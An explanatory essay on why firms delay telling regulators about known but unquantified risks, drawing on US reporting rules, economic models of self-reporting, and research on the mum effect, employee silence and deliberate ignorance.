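# Why organisations delay telling regulators about risks they know of, and whether AI developers do the same

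## Known risks, unquantified risks and the duty to report

Many organisations have a legal duty to tell someone outside when they learn that their products or activities may be dangerous, or that they may have broken a rule. Drug companies must report to a medicines agency, carmakers to a road safety agency, and listed companies to their investors. California's SB 53 similarly requires developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to report certain safety incidents. Organisations often report long after someone inside first had the information. Economists, psychologists, medical researchers and public inquiries have tried to explain the delay.

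An *overseer* is any body with a right to hear of a risk or breach, such as a regulator, a government agency or the organisation's own board. *Self-disclosure* is an organisation's own report to its overseer, whether required by law or voluntary. The hardest reports to time concern a *known but unquantified risk*, which is a hazard or possible breach that people in the organisation have identified but whose probability, extent or potential harm they cannot yet state. For example, an engineer who has found one cracked part knows that the part can crack, but not whether one in ten will crack or one in ten thousand. Finding out before raising the alarm is often good engineering, and it is also the most respectable reason for not telling the overseer.

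A regulator may hear nothing about a risk because the organisation is delaying its report, is concealing the risk, or never looked for it. Gaskin (2026), in *What the Enforcement Record Says About 'Timely' Disclosure*, reviewed nearly two dozen US enforcement actions against companies and found examples of delay and concealment. Albemarle, a chemicals company, waited more than nine months to disclose misconduct it had confirmed in one part of its business. Panasonic Avionics learned of bribery allegations through a whistleblower and a civil lawsuit, investigated them, and in the words of its settlement "chose not to voluntarily report". It disclosed only after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked for documents. That is closer to concealment, although the settlement describes a choice not to volunteer information rather than an effort to hide evidence.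 While a company stays silent, an outsider can't tell delay from concealment, and in its eighth month Albemarle's delay would have looked just like a decision never to report.

Reporting laws mostly do not penalise an organisation that has nothing to report because it never looked for risks. Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, requires chemical companies to report substantial risks that they learn of. In the questions and answers of *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says that companies need not search for such information. But EPA treats as "known" anything a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know, and it does not accept negligence or deliberate avoidance as an excuse.

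### From event to report

Between a mishap and the overseer's first news of it lie five steps. Take an invented company with 40,000 gas boilers in people's homes.

1. Event: on 3 March a valve sticks in one boiler and carbon monoxide leaks into a kitchen.
2. Detection: on 10 March a company technician finds the stuck valve and enters it in the service log.
3. Escalation to someone with authority: on 14 April a regional manager, who has just read a third entry of the same kind, tells the head of product safety.
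4. Determination that the threshold is met: on 20 June, after laboratory tests, the safety committee concludes that the valve is dangerous enough to report.
5. Report: on 25 June the company writes to the regulator.

The company reported the fault 107 days after its technician found it and five days after its committee reached a decision. Both figures are true, but the press release would probably use the second. The *awareness date* is 10 March, when the company first had the information. On 20 June, the committee decided what the information meant. Between those dates, the company had a known but unquantified risk. It knew that the valve could stick, but not in how many of the 40,000 homes it would.

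A *reporting clock* is the time that a law or policy allows between a defined starting event and the report. The starting event usually matters more than the number of days. The boiler company is on time under a five-day clock that starts at the determination, but 47 days late under a sixty-day clock that starts at the awareness date.

US prosecutors offer leniency to companies that disclose misconduct in a "timely" way, but they have not defined when the time starts to run. Gaskin found nine cases in which a company received credit for timely disclosure, and only two of the official documents gave any measurable time. One of those two companies had reported within three months of identifying possible misconduct and within hours of confirming it internally. Its delay could be measured from either point, because none of the letters specified whether time ran from the first allegation, the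 end of a preliminary inquiry or internal confirmation.

### What an organisation knows

An awareness date treats an organisation as able to be aware of something, though strictly only the people in it can be. The simplest legal solution is to attribute to the company whatever an employee learns at work. EPA's *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978) adopts a version of this rule, under which a business has obtained information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it obtains it. On that test, the boiler company knew on 10 March if the technician understood what a stuck gas valve can do. If the technician thought it was only a nuisance, the date would be later, closer to April.

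Many commenters objected that EPA's draft would produce ill-considered, premature reports and that it was unfair to make employees answer both as individuals and as agents of the company. EPA partly gave way. An employee who passes the information up through a proper internal procedure has met the duty to report, as long as the company then tells the employee in writing whether it reported and, if it did not, that the employee may go to EPA directly. The company's deadline still runs from the day the employee obtained the information, so a slow internal procedure leaves the company less time to report.

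Attribution works when one person holds enough of the facts, but often nobody does. The legal idea of *collective knowledge* addresses this by adding up what different employees know and treating the total as the company's knowledge. Its best-known US authority, United States v. Bank of New England (1987), concerned a failure to report. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a bank that had not reported a customer's large cash withdrawals, made with several cheques at a time, each below the $10,000 reporting line. The trial judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a second employee knew another part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide their work into compartments and the law has to take account of it.

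The main objection is that combining what several employees innocently knew can attribute to an organisation a guilty state of mind that no person in it had. A different federal appeals court took that view in United States v. Science Applications International Corp. (2010). It overturned a verdict of knowingly false claims because the jury could have reached it by combining the knowledge of employees who had never been in contact. The objection is strong where the law punishes intent, but weaker against a duty to report, because a report need not imply that anyone did wrong.

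A practical objection remains even there, because nobody can report a pattern that nobody has seen. EPA's revised guidance of 2003 gives the example of a group of exposed workers who feel dizzy, while preliminary experiments on the same chemical show neurological damage. EPA treats the two facts together as reportable, though the dizziness alone might not be. If the plant nurse has the first fact and a laboratory in another city has the second, the reporting period would start before any employee knew enough to report. Yet if that excused the company, it would have good reason to keep the nurse and the laboratory apart. EPA deals with this by making companies responsible for setting up procedures that move such information quickly. Companies seem the right ones to bear that burden, although this leaves room for argument about exactly when a company became aware.

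### Where the clock starts

A *reporting threshold* is the condition that turns information into something an organisation must report. US drug law puts it about as early as it can go, at the receipt of information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a company must report each adverse event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. "Serious" covers death, hospitalisation, lasting disability, birth defects and events of similar weight; "unexpected" means that the drug's current label does not list the event. The event counts whether or not anyone thinks that the drug caused it. The company investigates after it has reported, and sends what it finds as a follow-up. It must state the date on which it received the information, so the awareness date is on the form. It may also deny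 that the report admits anything about the drug. (Whether companies meet the deadline is a separate matter.)

This design has one gap. When an event comes from a study of a drug already on the market, the company must file a 15-day report only if the company itself concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid large numbers of reports about patients who fall ill for unrelated reasons.

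For carmakers, that conclusion normally triggers the duty to report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulation *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires a manufacturer to report within five working days after a defect "has been determined to be safety related" by either the manufacturer or the agency. Missing numbers do not extend the deadline. The first report must identify the vehicles and describe the defect, but the manufacturer can send the total number of vehicles and the estimated share with the defect once it has confirmed them. The truck maker International Harvester once asked for 15 days because its computer runs took that long. In *FMVSR Interpretation*, Carter (1971) refused on NHTSA's behalf, saying that the company could send the late figures when it had them and that manufacturers might have to change how they gathered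 data.

The regulation sets no deadline for making the determination itself, which can take months. It does require the manufacturer to supply a chronology of the warranty claims, field reports and other information behind its decision, including the date it received each, so NHTSA can later work out when the manufacturer became aware of the problem. In litigation against General Motors in the 1980s, a federal judge held that a carmaker does not escape its duty by declining to reach a conclusion. But the agency must still prove, in hindsight, when a reasonable manufacturer would have reached one.

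The test for chemical companies lies between these two. Under the U.S. Code, a company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk must inform EPA immediately. Since 2003, EPA has interpreted "immediately" as within 30 calendar days, except in emergencies; before that, the limit was 15 working days. The agency's 1977 draft also covered information that "may suggest" a substantial risk, but EPA dropped the phrase after commenters questioned its authority to ask for so much. It added that reasonable support is not conclusive proof and typically comes earlier.

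This is the regime that deals most directly with risks nobody has measured. EPA defines a substantial risk by the seriousness of the effect and the probability that it occurs, and leaves the economic benefits of the chemical out of account. It then lets seriousness stand in for probability. For cancer, birth defects or death, a company needs almost no evidence about exposure, since the mere fact that the chemical is on sale will do. Preliminary results from unfinished studies can be reportable too. For acute poisoning, EPA even supplies numbers. If an oral dose below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half the test animals, the company should report without considering exposure; between 50 and 500 milligrams, it should weigh exposure first. The worse the possible harm, the less the company has to know about its likelihood before it reports. (The statute binds companies and EPA's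 guidance does not, though the agency takes the guidance into account when it enforces the law.)

Under ASC 450, the US accounting standard on loss contingencies, a company must charge a loss to its accounts only when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount, as Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* explains. A loss contingency is a possible loss that depends on a future event, such as the outcome of a lawsuit. Kelley Drye's *Financial Accounting Standards Board Opts to Postpone Changes to Contingencies Disclosure*, a law firm's note from 2010, sets out the three grades of likelihood: "probable" means likely to occur, "remote" means unlikely, and "reasonably possible" means anything in between.

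A loss that nobody can estimate stays out of the profit figure, but the company may still have to disclose it in the notes to the accounts. PwC's *US GAAP* reproduces the wording of a companion standard, ASC 275, on contingencies that fall under ASC 450. When disclosure is required, the company must either give a figure or a range for the possible loss, or "state that such an estimate cannot be made". This wording is old, and PCAOB's *AU Section 337B*, from the US regulator of auditors, has nearly the same words in a passage on losses that arise after the date of the accounts. So a company that faces a serious lawsuit and has no idea what it will cost can describe the lawsuit and write that it has no estimate. According to Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees*, SEC staff comment when a company leaves out a figure because its estimates lack "precision and confidence",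 and they often challenge companies that book a large liability without any indication of it in earlier filings.

None of these rules was written for boilers, but the invented case shows how far apart they are.

| Threshold | Start of the clock | Report due | Report of 25 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of information, 15 calendar days | 10 March, the technician's log entry | 25 March | 92 days late |
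| Reasonable support for a substantial risk, 30 calendar days | 14 April at the latest, when one manager has three cases in hand | 14 May | 42 days late |
| Determination, 5 working days | 20 June, the committee's decision | Five working days later | On time |
| Probability and estimability | No daily clock; the date of the accounts | With the next accounts, once a loss is reasonably possible | Separate from the accounts, which can state that no estimate is possible |

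If the safety committee postpones its meeting until September, the deadlines in the first two rows do not change. The company might argue that three stuck valves do not yet reasonably support a conclusion of substantial risk, but an overseer can test that argument against the evidence without asking what the committee thought. In the determination row, the deadline also moves to September, unless the overseer can show that the company should have decided sooner. The accounting row falls between these cases, because managers judge for themselves whether a loss is remote or reasonably possible. They can defer disclosure by maintaining that the loss is remote, but not by saying that they cannot estimate it.

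## Economic models of reporting now or waiting

A firm may prefer to miss one of these deadlines even when it could meet it, and once it has missed the deadline, it may prefer never to report. Economists model both decisions as a comparison of costs. Most of their models can be worked through by hand, and they yield fairly definite predictions about which penalties and discounts would lead firms to report sooner.

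### The price of confessing

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start from an authority that cannot afford to inspect everyone. It inspects a fraction of firms and fines the offenders it finds heavily enough to make up for those it misses. Kaplow and Shavell then let an offender come forward before any inspection and pay a smaller sanction, *r*. An offender that stays silent faces an inspection with probability *p* and, if the inspection happens, a larger sanction, *s*. If it cares only about its average cost, it will report when

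*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If an offender has a one-in-ten chance of being inspected and the fine is 100, staying silent costs it 10 on average, so it reports as long as reporting costs 10 or less.

Lower penalties for offenders that report themselves need not weaken deterrence. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule. Without self-disclosure, the authority inspects 100 firms, catches about 20 offenders and collects 2,000 in fines of 100 each. If it instead lets firms that report themselves settle for 10, all 200 offenders report and it again collects 2,000. It then has to inspect only one in ten of the remaining 800 firms, which saves 20 inspections. Breaking the rule costs a firm 10 on average either way. Offenders that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known 10 instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 100.

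If the authority sets *r* correctly, every offender in the model reports. Real offenders often don't, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons. First, the discount may be too small. They think this is common, because penalties often fall only modestly for those who confess, even where the chance of punishment is well below one. Second, some offenders underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or don't realise they have broken a rule, like a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is regulated. Third, some have good reason to think nobody will find out.

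In practice, *r* also includes much that regulators don't set, such as the recall itself, lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. Most of *r* may therefore remain even if a regulator waives its whole fine.

The discount needed to make an offender confess also depends on the strength of the evidence. With a fine of 100, an offender facing a 90% chance of detection needs a discount of only 10, while one facing a 10% chance needs a discount of 90. Kaplow and Shavell would therefore give a large reduction to someone who confesses when the police have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. They also allow for inspection errors. If the authority inspects half of all firms but wrongly clears 40% of the guilty firms it inspects, the expected fine falls from 50 to 30, and the fine for confessing must fall too.

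A demanding standard of proof would have the same effect, since more guilty firms would escape punishment. The US road safety agency has to prove when a carmaker should have recognised a defect, so a carmaker that delays probably risks less than the maximum fine suggests.

### Waiting to see

Kaplow and Shavell's offender knows *p* from the start. Feess and Walzl (2006), in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, assume instead that offenders learn their own chance of detection only after the act, for example by discovering whether there was a witness. Suppose that *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, that the fine is 100 and that the authority charges 30 for a confession, which equals the average expected fine. An offender whose *p* is 0.5 reports and pays 30 instead of an expected 50. An offender whose *p* is 0.1 keeps quiet, at an expected cost of 10. Before the act, an offender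 can therefore expect to pay 20 on average rather than 30. The difference is the *option value of waiting*, which is what an organisation gains by postponing a report until it knows more, because it may then find that it doesn't need to report.

Would-be offenders can count on that gain, so it weakens deterrence. Feess and Sarel (2021), in *Optimal Fine Reductions for Self-Reporting*, explain that discounts save enforcement costs and reduce harm through early detection, but offenders know they can fall back on the lenient sanction if detection turns out to be likelier than they expected. In the 2006 model, if the chances of detection are spread evenly over a range, the authority should offer a smaller discount when that range is wider. With other distributions, some effects favour a smaller discount and others a larger one.

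In *Optimal Self-Reporting Schemes with Multiple Stages and Option Values*, Feess and Walzl (2005) model offenders who can report either before any investigation or after detection but before conviction. They conclude that the authority should reduce fines at both stages, even though the reductions alone lead to more violations. Innes (2000) finds that when offenders differ in their chance of detection, even the best scheme draws reports only from those at high risk of detection.

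In these models, the offender knows what it did and waits to learn whether anyone will notice. A firm that knows of a risk but hasn't quantified it is also waiting to learn whether there is anything to report. An overseer might tolerate a delay to check whether a hazard is real, but probably not a delay to see whether anyone has noticed it.

### A month's inquiry

Suppose a firm thinks a suspected hazard is real with probability 0.3. It can report the hazard today, or it can wait a month for an inquiry to show whether the hazard is real and report only if it is. Reporting today costs 40, whether or not the hazard proves real, and reporting after the inquiry costs 50. If the hazard is real, there is a 0.1 chance that the overseer discovers it during the month of waiting, in which case the firm pays 100.

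Reporting now costs 40. Waiting costs nothing if the hazard is not real. If it is real, the firm pays 100 with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.9, so waiting costs

0.3 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50) = 16.5

The firm does much better by waiting, mainly because there is a 70% chance that it will have nothing to report. It would need to be about 73% sure that the hazard was real to report at once.

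Suppose instead that a report which proves groundless costs only 5, perhaps because the overseer keeps it confidential and closes the file quickly. Reporting now then costs 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5, slightly less than waiting. The firm reports at once if it is more than 25% sure that the risk is real, a threshold almost fifty percentage points lower than before.

Other changes work much less well. The table takes the original costs and alters one thing at a time.

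| What changes | Original value | Value at which reporting now becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a report that proves groundless | 40 | Below about 6.4 |
| Cost of every report, groundless or not | 40 | Below about 7.8 |
| Extra cost of a late report | 10 | Above about 97 |
| Penalty if the overseer discovers the hazard first | 100 | Above about 883 |
| Chance of discovery during the month, if the hazard is real | 0.1 | None, since even certain discovery costs only 30 on average |

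The lateness penalty discourages firms that have missed the deadline from reporting at all. Adding 97 raises a firm's loss from a late report to 137, which is more than the 100 it loses if the overseer discovers the hazard. Such a firm would do better to stay silent, even if it was certain that the overseer would find out.

All these figures assume that the firm reports once the inquiry has confirmed the hazard, but the costs don't force it to. At the end of the month it faces the choice in Kaplow and Shavell's model. A late report costs 50 and silence costs 100 times the chance of later discovery, so the firm reports only if that chance is at least one half. If the chance is 0.2, silence costs 20, and waiting and then keeping quiet costs 0.3 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20) = 8.4, which is less than the cost of reporting now, even when a groundless report costs only 5. A penalty for lateness doesn't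 help either, because a firm that never reports never pays it. With groundless reports that cheap, the firm reports now only if the chance of later discovery is about 0.46 or higher. So on these figures the overseer needs both a cheap way for firms to report a suspicion and a good chance of discovering what they leave out.

Even reports that are easy to make cost the authority money to handle, and Kaplow and Shavell show that these costs can wipe out the savings from self-disclosure. If an inspection costs the authority 5 and processing a payment costs 1, then at an inspection rate of one in ten, each confession saves 0.5 in inspections but adds 0.9 in processing. The commenters who warned EPA about premature reports had a similar worry, since a scheme that invites reports of suspicions will receive many that turn out to be unfounded.

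The example also assumes, optimistically, that the inquiry settles the matter. Suppose instead that the month ends with no answer and no discovery. A real hazard might have come to light by now, so the firm lowers its estimate of the probability that the hazard is real from 0.3 to about 0.28. Any report is now late and costs 50, while waiting another month costs about 15. The firm therefore waits again, and can reason the same way the month after. Even if the charge for lateness rose by another 10 every month, the second month of waiting would cost only about 18. A risk that stays unquantified can therefore go unreported for a long time, even though the firm never decides to conceal it and each postponement looks sensible by itself.

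The firm takes account of what happens to its customers while it waits only to the extent that the penalty reflects it. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early notice of a toxic spill can limit the damage, but offenders in their model choose only whether to report, so the model includes no benefit from reporting sooner.

### What an overseer can infer from silence

In the example, the overseer draws no conclusion from the firm's silence. Disclosure theory, a branch of economics mostly about sellers and investors, suggests that the overseer should. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom argued that silence should reveal bad news, through a process economists call *unravelling*.

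Suppose ten boiler makers have each measured how often their valves stick, and the rates run from 1 to 10 in every 10,000. A maker can publish its rate at no cost and cannot lie about it. If all ten stay silent, buyers assume that each has the average rate, 5.5, so the makers with rates of 1 to 5 gain by publishing. The average among the remaining five is 8, so the makers at 6 and 7 publish too. The maker at 8 follows, then the one at 9, until only the worst maker is silent and everybody can work out its rate.

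Dye (1985) showed that this breaks down when outsiders cannot tell whether a firm knows anything. If there are also ten makers that have never measured their valves, and their true rates also average 5.5, the four makers with rates of 7 to 10 can hide among them by staying silent. The silent makers average about 6.4, so the maker at 6 still gains by publishing, but the four worst look better than they are. If only one maker had never measured its valves, only the makers at 9 and 10 could hide.

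When a risk is known but unquantified, an overseer usually cannot tell whether a silent firm has found nothing, is still measuring or already has the answer, which is the position Dye described. US carmakers must file a chronology, but the agency receives it only after they have reported, so it does not help the agency interpret their silence before then. A firm that suspects bad news also has some reason not to measure the risk, because it can then truthfully say that it does not know.

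### Choosing not to dig

*Essays on the Economics of Corporate Regulatory Disclosures* (Bogachek, 2019) models a manager who chooses whether to report a problem in the company's financial controls now or wait. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of US listed companies must assess these controls every year and disclose any *material weakness*, a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. Congress wanted these warnings to come before the errors. But according to figures for 2014 that Bogachek cites, auditors gave an adverse opinion on controls at 6% of 3,874 companies, while 11.3% announced a *restatement*, which is a correction to accounts already published.

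In the model, which she developed with Miles Gietzmann, a manager finds and discloses an error, then must decide whether to look for its cause. A proper search takes effort and may turn up a material weakness. A manager who chooses not to "dig deeper" can apply a laxer standard and report no weakness without lying, because they haven't found one. They then hope that the auditor doesn't find one either.

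In one model, a manager earns a bonus for reporting a weakness before the auditor finds it, and pays a penalty if the auditor finds one that the manager did not report. Under some combinations of costs and penalties, all managers search for weaknesses, while under others only the more able ones do. Less able managers would often search and find nothing, so they skip the search and accept the risk that the auditor will find a weakness.

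Bogachek illustrates how weak the incentive to search can be. Suppose that the auditor never misses a weakness, that three companies in four have sound controls, and that the manager has a 90% chance of spotting an error and then a 90% chance of tracing its cause. Without a bonus, the manager will spend effort worth only about a fifth of the penalty (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9). To justify effort worth as much as the penalty, the bonus would have to be about four times the penalty. As with the month's inquiry, a penalty loses most of its force when there is probably nothing to find.

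Disclosure is also expensive. The studies that Bogachek collects link reports of material weakness to falling share prices, lower pay for finance chiefs and audit fees that stay high even after the company has fixed the problem. One of them, by Rice, Weber and Wu, found that lawsuits, regulatory sanctions and management turnover were more likely when a company had reported a weakness before its restatement. This fits the idea that an early report makes it harder for managers to claim later that they did not know. If so, *r* should include the loss of that defence. In research by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), which the thesis also cites, some finance chiefs admitted to delaying bad news in the hope that things would improve and they would never have to release it.

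Bogachek then examined 9,377 US public companies between 2005 and 2014. She classed 5,564 as "timely" and 121 as "delaying", because they disclosed their first weakness in the year after a restatement. The delaying companies were more profitable than the timely ones and were financially similar to companies that never reported a weakness. They were less likely to have a new auditor, and their problems more often involved revenue or tax accounts. Bogachek suggests that their managers' pay may have depended more on current results, and that long-serving auditors may have grown complacent.

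These results fit the model without confirming it. A restatement followed a year later by an admitted weakness could come from a manager who gambled or from one who spent that year honestly looking for the cause. The 121 companies are only about 2% of those that disclosed a weakness. Any company that gambled and was never caught would be among the 975 that issued only a restatement or the 2,717 that disclosed nothing. Bogachek reports associations and draws no causal conclusion, which seems right.

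### Unknown odds and divided firms

Most of these models assume that the person deciding knows the true value of *p*. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naive Offenders* (2018) starts from findings in criminology that people's perceived risk of detection often differs substantially from the true risk. It divides offenders into those who always know the level of enforcement and those who rely on their impressions until the authority reveals it, so the authority has to decide whether to reveal it. If firms underestimate their risk, publishing what inspectors find should bring in more reports, but if they overestimate it, the authority may prefer not to publish.

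With an unfamiliar hazard, nobody may know *p*, including the overseer. A firm that thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 should compare costs as though *p* were 0.3, the average, though a cautious firm may lean towards the certain cost of reporting. The uncertainty matters more when the firm expects to learn more soon, for example whether anyone else is investigating, because waiting then has more option value.

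The overseer has a harder problem because it must set *r* without knowing the *p* that firms expect. If it overestimates that *p*, it sets the penalty for confessing too high and few firms come forward. If it underestimates it, it reduces the penalty more than it needed to and weakens deterrence.

The chance of detection also depends on the size of the risk. A valve that sticks in one home in ten will certainly attract attention, while one that sticks in one home in ten thousand may never do so. So a firm that doesn't know the size of the risk doesn't know its chance of detection either, and it can learn about both from the same laboratory tests. Even the managers who ordered the tests may find it hard to say whether they were waiting to learn about the risk or about the chance of detection.

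The models also treat the firm as a single decision-maker. Bogachek separates the owner from the manager, but her manager still spots the error, investigates it and bears the consequences. In a real boiler company, the technician who sees the stuck valve, the manager who could pay for tests and the executive who would face the regulator are different people. An executive who expects to leave within the year may count the 40 for reporting now in full but ignore most of the 100 for later discovery, because a successor will have to deal with it. If the technician's doubts are softened as they pass up the company, the executive may also be working with a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.3.

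## How bad news slows down inside organisations

The economic models assume that somebody at the boiler company weighs the costs and chooses to wait. A report can also be late although nobody chose anything. Suppose that a warning has to pass through four levels of the company before it reaches an executive who can write to the regulator, and that each level passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is

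0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

Suppose a warning must pass through four levels of an organisation, and each level has an 80% chance of passing it on. About 59% of warnings will be lost. If anyone who fails to pass a warning on can try again at the next monthly meeting, with the same odds, every warning eventually arrives, but 59% arrive late and the average delay across all warnings is one month.

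The sum leaves out parallel channels, such as a complaints desk or a safety hotline, which may carry the same warning. With two independent chains of four levels, the chance that at least one message gets through rises to 65%, about the same as cutting a single chain from four levels to two (64%). But parallel channels are rarely independent, and if people in both chains keep quiet because they fear the same director, the second chain adds little. People also repeat their warnings, and a report of a third stuck valve is more persuasive than a report of the first. On the other hand, the sum assumes that each level either passes a warning on whole or drops it, whereas real warnings can get weaker. If each level cuts the stated probability of a hazard by a fifth, a technician's estimate of 0.3 reaches the executive as 0.12.

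The 0.8 is only an illustration. Psychologists and management researchers have, however, found several reasons why the true figure should be below 1.

### The mum effect

The *mum effect* is people's reluctance to pass on bad news to those it concerns. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970, after an experiment described in The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. Participants, who thought they were there to compare deodorants, overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once because there was news for him. Some heard that the news was very good, others that it was very bad. When Lester walked in, nine participants with good news told him everything straight away, but only two with bad news did. Those with bad news were more likely to tell him to call home without mentioning what kind of news it was. Both groups felt equally responsible for passing the message on.

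In one experiment, participants hesitated to pass on bad news even though they had not caused it and did not work for the recipient, so fear of blame explains little of their reluctance. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson proposed in 1986 that people hesitate to avoid looking callous. They had participants give someone a test result, and participants were slower to give bad results than good ones only when they believed they were visible to the recipient. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a 2017 experiment with 309 people, found by contrast that participants were more reluctant to give bad news than good news whether the recipient had contacted them in person, by text or by email, which fits a private dislike of causing distress. The difference matters in practice because an anonymous hotline should help messengers who worry about how they look but do less for those who hate upsetting people.

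People may also be more reluctant to pass on bad news when it is important. O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Except in Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important.

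### Failing software projects

Workplace experiments on bad news have focused on software projects, which often fail after several people on the team knew something was wrong. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied how much damage a participant's silence about a troubled project would cause and how much wrongdoing the participant had observed. This line of research divides the decision to report into three steps. People judge whether anyone ought to report the problem, then whether it is their own responsibility, and then whether they are willing to do it. An engineer who thinks the problem should be reported may still assume that a colleague has already told the boss.

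*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly, with mixed results. As in the original, participants who thought that someone ought to report the trouble felt more responsible for reporting it, but only for reports inside the organisation. Those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the reverse of the original finding. Participants who saw the project as riskier did not reliably conclude that someone should report it. This last result fits poorly with the economic models, in which a firm that thinks a hazard more likely is always more inclined to report it.

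*Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) describes two more role-playing experiments with US students. In one, 192 students imagined that they had found a serious defect in a software module, and Park kept the answers of 159. The students read that either they or an outside supplier was responsible for the module, and that delivery was either a month or a year away. They were more willing to report the defect when they could blame the supplier. Those with only a month left were more likely to think that the problem deserved reporting and that reporting it was their job. An unmeasured hazard usually has no deadline, so people probably treat it like the project with a year to go.

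### Learning to stay silent

Some people don't even consider whether to raise a particular warning, because they have learned from experience not to bother. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 part-time MBA students at one university who worked full-time in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise with a boss an issue they considered important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up.

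The most common subject of silence was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Problems with how the organisation worked came next, at 35%, while 20% mentioned ethics or fairness. Most interviewees gave several reasons:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
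| An organisation closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Damage to working relationships | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm to someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

A company's promise not to punish anyone for raising concerns addresses the fear of retaliation in this table and perhaps some of the worry about labels, but it does nothing for the quarter who thought that no one would act. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the problem and were equally uncomfortable raising it. This makes it risky to count on parallel channels, since everyone who knows about a problem may keep quiet.

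Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken set out a theory of shared silence among employees in 2000. It starts with managers who dislike negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested and poorly informed. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, set up no formal way for staff to send criticism upwards, and react badly when they receive it anyway. Employees see what happens to those who speak up, discuss it with each other, and come to believe that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. The managers then hear little bad news and can easily take the silence as a sign that all is well.

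Park's other experiment tested part of this theory. He kept 250 of the 310 students who took part. Each imagined working for a software company and finding a bug that no one else on the team knew about. Park varied whether the company had formal upward channels and decentralised decisions, whether the project manager welcomed bad news, and whether top managers resembled the student in ethnicity, age and gender. All three influenced how risky or futile speaking up seemed, which in turn influenced willingness to report. The three questions about this climate correlated with willingness at between 0.38 and 0.65, and the questions about personal responsibility at between 0.38 and 0.46. So the students' sense of duty seems to have mattered no more than how they expected the boss to react, although both sets of figures come from a single questionnaire. Park and Keil later published the experiment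 in *Organizational Silence and Whistle-Blowing on IT Projects* (2009).

Managers can also hear bad news and carry on. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* studies this in another role-playing experiment. Participants were willing to scale a project back when they saw the message as relevant, so a warning that seems irrelevant may have no effect.

### Choosing not to know

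A manager can avoid passing on bad news by not finding it. This is usually called *deliberate ignorance*, and the best-known experiment on it is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, a 2007 paper by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang. Participants could choose $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. Of 19 people who saw all the figures, 74% chose the equal split.

Another 32 people saw only their own payments. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and participants could click a button to find out which at no cost, but about 44% didn't. When the hidden payments matched those in the first version, only 38% chose the fair option. Many people who would not knowingly take $4 from a stranger to gain $1 were apparently willing to risk doing so if they hadn't checked. The groups were small, but *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis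 by Linh Vu and colleagues, found that about 40% of participants across such experiments preferred not to know.

When Bogachek's managers decline to look for the cause of an accounting error, they are calculating the odds of being caught. Dana's participants faced no auditor or penalty, so they were presumably protecting their own view of themselves. A product manager could put off a laboratory test for the same reason, and might sincerely attribute the delay to the budget.

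### From students to companies

These experiments are better evidence about individuals than about firms. Park's students said what they would do with an imaginary boss, which may differ from what they would do with a real boss and a mortgage. They also knew the software was faulty, whereas someone who knows of a risk that hasn't been quantified is warning of harm that may never happen. That uncertainty should make it easier to keep quiet, but Park's experiments cannot show how much easier.

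Evidence from workplaces mostly agrees with the laboratory findings. The Decision Lab describes a 1986 survey by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani of more than 300 public utility employees. Employees distorted information less when they trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor supportive, and more when their own role was unclear. The distortion they studied included common practices such as emphasising some parts of a message while summarising others. According to *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management*, Snow and colleagues found in 2007 that more than 60% of the project reports they examined were biased, generally towards optimism.

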